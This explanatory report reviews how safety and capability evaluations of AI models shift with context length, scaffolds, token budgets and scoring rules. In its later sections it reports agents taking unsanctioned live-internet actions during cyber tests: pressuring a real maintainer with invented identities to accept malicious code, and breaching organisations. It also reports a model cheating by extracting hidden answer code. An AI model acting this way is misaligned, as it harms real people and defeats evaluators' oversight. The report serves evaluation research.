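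*Recall*, the share of unsafe passages that a classifier flags, fell by an average of 50 percentage points, from 73 to 23 per cent. The falls ranged from 15 to 86 points. The share of harmless inputs correctly passed as safe barely changed on average, but this doesn't show that the classifiers still worked, because a classifier that flags nothing also passes every harmless input. At 32,000 words, ShieldGemma passed all of the harmless text and flagged none of the unsafe text.

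Recall might fall because length itself disrupts a classifier, or because the unsafe passage has less influence when it makes up a smaller share of the text, which Chen and colleagues call *dilution*. To separate the two effects, they filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, which lengthened the text without diluting it. Recall then fell from 85 to 68 per cent, compared with 76 to 25 per cent when the same passages were placed in harmless text. Length accounted for about 18 points of the drop and dilution for most of the rest.

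Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this. A language model gives each token a weight, called *attention*, that affects how much the token contributes to the result. The share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the surrounding text grew. When Chen and colleagues removed the surrounding text, recall rose from 48 to 70 per cent.

If dilution is the main cause, cutting a long text into pieces should help, and it did. Chen and colleagues split each text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on its length. Each classifier checked the pieces separately and flagged the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. On their main benchmark, which penalises both missed passages and false alarms, the six classifiers' average score rose from 65 to 82 out of 100.

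However, cutting a file into more pieces raises the chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces, independently of one another, a harmless file cut into 64 pieces has a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of at least one false alarm. Cutting can also separate two passages that are harmful only when read together.

### When length alone makes little difference

Some newer results show little effect. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested about fifteen models on harmful requests that were stated outright. The average safety rate fell from 100 per cent with no added text to 95 per cent at 64,000 tokens, although one model's rate fell to 55 per cent.

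Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, found both a null result and a large effect in one experiment. An agent first receives a safety rule, for example that it must ask before deleting any email. It later returns to the same kind of task after either a short or a long history of harmless conversation. In half the runs the user restates the rule, and in the other half the rule appears only in the earlier history. Nobody in the experiment tries to make the agent misbehave. The table shows how often the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

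| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, rule not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For GPT-5.5, the effect came almost entirely from the interaction between the length of the history and whether the rule was restated. The failures appeared only when the history was long and the rule was somewhere inside it, as it might well be for an assistant that has worked in the same office for weeks. An evaluator who started from a short history with the rule restated, and then changed one condition at a time, would have found that neither mattered. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, often broke the rule after a long history even when the user had just repeated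 it.

Shen and colleagues also built software that finds earlier rules, restates them and checks each action before it runs. With this software, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in their tests. Their experiment has 103 scenarios, so it could have missed rare failures.

How well a safeguard works in long contexts also depends on its type. According to *Constitutional adapters* (2026), safety instructions in the prompt worked about as well as other defences in short contexts, but in long ones the model did worse with them than without them. Defences that adjusted the model's internal calculations at every token remained effective in long contexts.

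*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When the context included 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. In a separate analysis that adjusted for similar behaviour earlier in the chat, longer contexts also led to more responses that encouraged delusions, but had no detectable effect on flattery or on helping users to do harm. The effect of length is hard to isolate, because the longest contexts could come only from long conversations, which may have differed from short ones in other ways.

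Each new turn also gives an agent another chance to act unsafely and a hostile user another chance to adapt. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents with tools, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5 per cent with one turn to 22 per cent in full-length conversations. The full-length rate was 11 per cent when the simulated user ignored the agent's replies and so could not adapt. But extra turns don't always make unsafe behaviour more common. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared limits of four and ten turns in the same scenarios. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent in the category for instability over long tasks, but stayed at 62.9 per cent in the category for agents that drift from their objective.

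### Why a single correction for length would fail

As the context got longer, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate went up and Grok's went down. An evaluator who runs short tests to save money therefore can't reliably allow for length by reducing the score by a fixed amount. Structural engineers can do something similar with load factors because they know that a heavier load brings a beam closer to failure.

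Even when longer contexts shift results in a consistent direction, the size of the shift can vary widely between models. On short texts, the classifiers WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had recalls of 86 and 84 per cent, so any correction based on the short score would predict almost the same result for both at 32,000 words. At that length, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69 per cent of the unsafe passages, while WildGuard caught 0.1 per cent. About 40 per cent of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable by then, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors. Subtracting the average loss of 50 points would have greatly underestimated GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's recall and greatly overestimated WildGuard's.

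A regulator could set the correction for the worst case and subtract 86 points from every classifier's score, much like lowering the pressure limit for every tank because some might be corroded. Almost every classifier would then score zero, including the one that lost only 15 points.

A short-context test supports claims about short contexts, and it is a quick way to reject a model that fails even there. Its result may also hold in longer contexts, but the developer has to show this for the particular model, safeguards and kind of document. None of the three documents discussed earlier, including the EU Code, explicitly requires tests at a stated context length.

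A few long tests can be enough to find a large effect. GPT-5.5 failed in 12.4 per cent of runs with a long history when the user did not restate the rule. At that rate, 25 independent runs would have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The chance would be only 22 per cent with short histories, or with long histories in which the user restated the rule. An evaluator who lengthened the context but still had the user restate the rule would therefore probably have seen no failures.

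## Do safety results hold when a model gets tools and a scaffold?

A scaffold changes what a model reads, much as a long document does. Depending on the scaffold, one copy of the model could read a whole contract, or ten copies could each read a tenth of it and pass their notes to an eleventh. For most published safety scores, testers put a question straight to the model, without a scaffold, and score its answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether such scores hold when the same model works inside a scaffold.

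### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. He pre-registered the study, publishing his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The 2,617 test questions fall into four sets. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people in short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions test whether a model picks the opinion the user seems to hold. These three sets are multiple choice. The fourth, from XSTest and OR-Bench, has 125 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones it should answer.

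Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, here for up to five rounds. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it once. In *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model ("workers") each answer one, and a final call combines their answers. After removing faulty records, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

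Across all the questions, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent under ReAct, 75.0 per cent under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent under map-reduce. The map-reduce rate is 7.3 points below the rate for direct answers, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

A small difference could mean that a scaffold has little effect or that the study was too small to detect its effect. To tell these apart, Gringras decided in advance that a change of less than 2 points either way would be too small to matter. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both fell inside that margin, which is good evidence that their average effects were small.

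This applies only to the average. On the four individual benchmarks, only four of the eight comparisons for these two scaffolds met the same test. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy on BBQ from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage did. An assistant with this fault might tell its user that the name of a contract's signer isn't in a file when it is.

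A higher score can also hide a safety problem. Map-reduce raised the average score on XSTest and OR-Bench by about 8 points, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1 per cent of them when prompted directly and 37.1 per cent under map-reduce. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2 per cent instead of 94.4. Three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so a model can raise its score by complying more often with everything.

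### The missing answer options

The largest loss under map-reduce was on TruthfulQA, where the average score fell from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent. Gringras traced the text through 150 map-reduce runs and found lettered answer options in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached the workers.

Suppose a question asks whether sugar makes children hyperactive and offers four answers. One worker might receive "What does sugar do to the body?" and another "Why do parents notice a change in behaviour?" Neither prompt includes the four answers. The final call includes them, but also the workers' notes, which may favour the popular belief or match none of the options.

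To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five of the models. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
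| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore seem to explain most of the loss for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. These shares are approximate, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

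People rarely give an office assistant lettered answer options, so this loss is partly a product of the test. But a scaffold could lose a safety instruction in the same way. Map-reduce passed the benchmark's standing instructions to the workers, but in a small pilot with a different scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, most calls kept the answer options and none kept the standing instructions.

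Scaffolds with the same name can have such differences. LangChain, a widely used software framework, has its own map-reduce design, in which the workers also see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions with the same model, accuracy fell by 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 points with Gringras's. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the gap is large. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to test with a scaffold equivalent to the one they expect people to use, and the fact that both use map-reduce would be weak evidence that they are equivalent.

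The prompts inside a scaffold can also change safety results. Gringras compared three chains that each made four calls to the model and differed only in how strictly the prompts told it to review its answer. The mildest prompts changed accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points in every model. The strictest, which told the model to look hard for bias, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Equally strict prompts about misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama 4. A test report that gave the number and order of the calls but not the prompts would omit the variable that caused these changes.

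### How 0.5 per cent can hide a large effect

Gringras also calculated how much of the variance in the results each factor explained, as Sobol indices do for a computer model. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent and the type of scaffold only 0.5 per cent. Yet on the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. It leaves out Gemini because a different version was tested on these questions by mistake.

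| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
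| *All five* | *33.8%* | *34.1%* | *36.0%* | *34.2%* | *+0.4 points* |

The gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average barely changes. The 0.5 per cent measures only differences between the scaffolds' averages. The scaffold's interactions with the model, the benchmark or both explained roughly another 2.8 per cent. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis for checking whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between the agent and the task.

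Even 2.8 per cent seems low beside a swing of that size. It is this low because each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, and such outcomes vary a great deal whatever the scaffold. In an equal mix of direct and map-reduce answers to the sycophancy questions, Opus resisted the user 40.6 per cent of the time, so the variance of a single answer is 0.406 × 0.594, or 0.241. The rate for each set-up is 8.4 points from that average, which contributes a variance of 0.084², or 0.0071. The scaffold therefore explains only 2.9 per cent of the variance, although map-reduce cut the number of answers in which Opus resisted the user by about a third.

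A share of variance is useful for deciding which factors to study, but it doesn't show how much a particular scaffold will change a particular model's score. To find that out, a buyer needs the model's score with and without the scaffold.

It isn't clear why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. Llama started at 11 per cent, so it had little room to get worse. Gringras also found that models agreed with the user in 74.6 per cent of cases where the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, and in 60.3 per cent of other cases. Opus's sub-questions repeated these details for about half the items, and Llama's for about a quarter. This is consistent with the difference between the two models, but Gringras looked for it after seeing the results and did not test whether removing the details would help.

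### Can one safety score rank the models?

A developer might want to average all these results into one safety score. Gringras estimated how well such a score would distinguish between models if he had chosen different scaffolds and benchmarks. He used the *generalizability coefficient*, G:

G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is the variance from real differences between models. V(error) is the variance from the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks and from other noise. G is 1 when the score reflects only real differences and 0 when it reflects none.

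Gringras estimated G at 0.251 and V(models) at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. For G to be 0.251, V(error) must be about 0.0021, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The choice of tests therefore moved the models' scores relative to one another by more than the models really differed, mainly because different models did well on different benchmarks.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be useless or quite good. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Gringras found it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, allowing repeats, and recalculating G each time. Opus was safe in 80.5 per cent of answers overall, while the other four models ranged from 66.8 to 70.5 per cent. About a third of the draws (0.8⁵) would leave out Opus, and the remaining models are hard to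 tell apart.

Gringras estimated that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise G to about 0.51, which may not be enough. He concluded that the evidence doesn't support using one combined score to decide whether to release a model, although he hadn't shown that such a score is worthless. A low G also doesn't mean that the individual results are unreliable. For instance, Opus's fall on the sycophancy questions doesn't depend on how anyone averages the benchmarks.

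### How much weight the study can bear

Gringras is the sole author and built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. The software might suit Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus's results, the loss under map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. Gringras released the code and called for an independent team to repeat the study with software built with another model.

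Some of his results also depended heavily on scoring. An earlier version of the study used keywords to identify refusals, while the current version uses another AI model as a judge. The keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a side test, a scoring program read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as answer option I. This made the gap between two commercial frameworks look like 48 points, when it was 15 after he corrected the error. His elaborate statistical checks had missed the error, which he found by reading the raw answers.

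Scores changed with the question format even without a scaffold. On 70 sycophancy questions, five models resisted the user 33.7 per cent of the time when they chose from multiple-choice options and 53.3 per cent when they wrote their own answers. GPT-5.2 ranked first in one format and Opus in the other. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the written ones, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

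The study also provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities or real tool use. Its benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, which are only proxies for whether an agent would do serious harm. The ReAct scaffold offered a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and only about a quarter of its runs used any of them. The scaffold's small average effect therefore doesn't show that safety results would hold for a model with email or a web browser.

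### Agents that behave differently each time

A model can also be unreliable when its tools and scaffold stay the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task. These Princeton researchers had urged NIST to give reliability as much weight as accuracy in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*. The comment drew on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and the current version of the study covers 15 models.

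The agents worked on 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. In some runs, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail 20 per cent of the time. They measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety with twelve metrics.

Their measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is the average, over all tasks, of

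(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs also make an agent look steadier than it is. One with a 70 per cent chance of success on every task would score 0.16 over a very large number of runs, but about 0.33 on average over five.

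Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

Safety did improve, and the newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent.

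The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark and warned that others could produce quite different results. The study shows that one successful run is weak evidence of reliable behaviour, but it can't show how much of the inconsistency a better scaffold would remove.

### One model with two scores on the same day

A better scaffold can make a large difference to what a model can do. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

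The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, since every model can use the standard harness. A regulator checking whether a model can do something dangerous has more reason to use the higher score, because a determined user would choose the better harness. If a rule set its limit at 80 per cent, Astra would be below it with the standard harness and well above it with the better one. Both scores measure capability, so they don't show whether the better harness makes a model more or less likely to attempt something harmful.

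### Test agents with a real internet connection

Researchers could measure how tool access affects safety by giving one model the same requests with and without working tools, and recording both what it agrees to do and what it does. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, covers part of this. Gringras cites its finding that leading models were unexpectedly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents, but that finding alone doesn't show that tools made them more willing.

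In several tests in 2026, AI agents' tools reached further than the testers expected. In one of them, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

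Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, although the activity had begun three days earlier.

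AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Like the lifeboat table, its judgement was valid only within a limited range, and the new models were outside it.

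The test also relied on other assumptions. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities, and expected the models' own training to keep them within the task. No one had told the agents what they must not do online, which AISI's technical report lists as a possible cause, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI's monitoring was also too general to catch the actions as they happened. A week earlier, AISI had reported on its blog that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. That gave some reason to doubt that agents would stay within the rules, although cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger.

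In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions did the same. A capable model, a very hard task, missing filters and an open connection may well have combined to cause the incident. AISI did not vary these one at a time, so no one can say how much each contributed. But without the open connection, the agents could not have reached anyone outside the test.

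Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents behave this way. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused material it had left online. AISI also couldn't tell when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Other tests went wrong because their isolation failed. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests,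 according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These cases show a weakness in rules that only require evaluators to report their settings. AISI could have accurately reported "internet access: on" without warning anyone about the danger. A report that described OpenAI's agents as isolated would have been wrong. To catch that kind of error, an evaluator has to check before the test what the agent can actually reach, and watch what it does during the test.

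AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests. It has also studied the same behaviour in simulations, where an agent can't harm anyone outside and evaluators can repeat a dangerous test, changing one condition at a time. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with its cyber filters off, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. However, an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in the real world.

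## How far does a capability score depend on the token budget?

Evaluators have to decide when to stop an agent, as well as which tools and scaffold to give it. They usually set a limit on tokens, turns, time or money, and an agent stopped before it finishes a task scores zero, however close it was.

### What an agent does with more tokens

An agent can spend a larger token budget on a longer attempt or on more attempts. A longer attempt gives it time to explore, notice mistakes and fix them. More attempts help even if the agent learns nothing from failing. For example, 500 attempts would almost certainly get past a safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts.

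A long attempt eventually produces more text than fits in the context window. *Compaction* lets the model continue by replacing the older part of the context with a summary it writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, used compaction whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the smallest window among its models. The summary can leave out information, such as a detail the agent needs later or a safety rule.

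Long attempts use tokens quickly because the model rereads its context every turn, and most budgets count those tokens each time. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 50 turns used about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns used about 16 million, or about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

Evaluators also differ in how they count tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached token (text the system has already processed and stored) as a tenth of one. If a fresh input token counts as one, a run with 9 million cached tokens, 800,000 fresh input tokens and 200,000 output tokens totals 2.1 million on this weighted count, compared with 10 million on a plain count.

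### Why success rises with the logarithm of tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from running their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

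Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget grows tenfold. If b is 20, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 20 points for an extra 9 million tokens. Gaining the next 20 points requires another 90 million.

About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks required between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could solve none of them.

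Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain why the average score rises smoothly with the token budget by looking at individual tasks. Successes on any one task tend to fall within a narrow range of budgets on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success rises in an S-shaped curve. Suppose ten tasks need 100,000 tokens, 200,000, 400,000 and so on. Each doubling of the budget then lets the model complete one more task and adds 10 percentage points to the average, although the success rate on each task doesn't rise steadily.

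The narrow range also means that retries can't always replace a longer attempt. If nearly every success on a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million each will probably all fail.

### How large are the gains?

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and compared scores at the token budgets other evaluators typically use with scores at much larger budgets. The table gives the average gains. For the two software benchmarks, the gains are measured from the top of the typical range.

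| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

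These figures are averages over models that differed widely. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already give those tests large budgets. A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks as the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens.

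AISI doesn't specify whether that 25 per cent is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative. In the same sentence, AISI reports a gain of about 22 per cent for Humanity's Last Exam at budgets up to 5 million tokens. That is very unlikely to mean 22 points, because the average score rose by only 11.9 points even measured from a budget of 64,000 tokens. Models scored about 66 per cent on the software benchmarks at their full budgets, so a relative gain of 25 per cent would mean a rise of about 13 points, from roughly 53 per cent.

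HealthBench scores hardly rose when the token budget was more than 600 times the usual one. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running a program, and that medical questions offer no such check. Another result from McFadyen and colleagues supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they weren't.

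### The longest tasks run out first

AISI compared how long a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. On the fitted curves, an hour-long task needs roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, though individual tasks vary widely around those curves. A fixed token budget that is ample for short tasks may therefore make long ones impossible.

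The effect of the token budget is clearest in AISI's simulated company networks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, three of five models were still improving at the 100-million limit. These networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them, so the results don't show that a model could attack a well-protected company.

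### One model on both sides of a limit

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI estimated that one recent model's 80 per cent time horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above two hours. This model would need them if the evaluator used the large budget but not the small one. If its horizon rose smoothly between the two points on logarithmic scales, it would cross the limit at about 16 million tokens. A standard that set the two-hour limit without setting a budget would therefore let the evaluator's choice of budget determine whether the safeguards applied.

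The right budget depends partly on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that high-budget scores indicate what well-resourced groups could do, while low-budget scores indicate what people with little money could do. But 50 million tokens may not be a large budget for an attacker. AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so someone who wanted to attack one target could afford many of them.

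### The trend changes too

AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, while older ones tend to level off sooner. On FrontierMath, for example, Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones. A small budget therefore understates models' capabilities by different proportions, so it can distort measurements of progress as well as individual scores.

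AISI puts the best current models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose the best model a year earlier had a horizon of 20 minutes at the smaller budget and 40 minutes at the larger one. For the same models, the horizon would then have doubled about 2.6 times in the year at the smaller budget, or once every 141 days, and 4.4 times at the larger one, or once every 83 days.

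The real trends differ by a similar proportion. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at the small budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the small budget and 40 to 50 days at the large one. If those rates lasted a year, the horizon would grow 16 to 44 times at the small budget and about 160 to 560 times at the large one, a difference that would matter to a government planning its cyber defences.

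The faster estimate is also less certain. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is beyond that range, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In the same month, AISI warned that without the small cap, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon.

### When the scoring rule matters as much

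How evaluators treat cheating can change a model's time horizon even when the token budget stays the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

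METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while AISI's larger budget raised its example model's horizon about sixfold. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is imprecise, but the scoring rule clearly had a large effect. For example, if an agent solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three, its success rate is 40 per cent when cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent when the evaluator excludes the tasks it cheated on and 70 per cent when cheating counts as success. Only the first is below the 50 per cent success rate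 that defines the horizon.

None of the three rules is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

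McFadyen and colleagues normally counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### The case for a small, fixed budget

More tokens don't always help. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance levelled off as attempts got longer. Retries helped less than they might have, because the agents had trouble telling which of their answers was right. The study left out methods that compress the context, so it doesn't contradict AISI's results with compaction.

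Other evidence suggests that the plateau may come later than researchers expect. METR researchers thought that models of the o1-preview generation would soon level off on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* that the scores kept rising as more data came in. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before, and restarting became a better use of tokens than continuing.

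In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten models used between 8.8 and 58.1 million tokens per run on the same kind of cyber challenge, and the models that used more did not reliably do better. This is compatible with AISI's curves, which compare one model with itself at different budgets.

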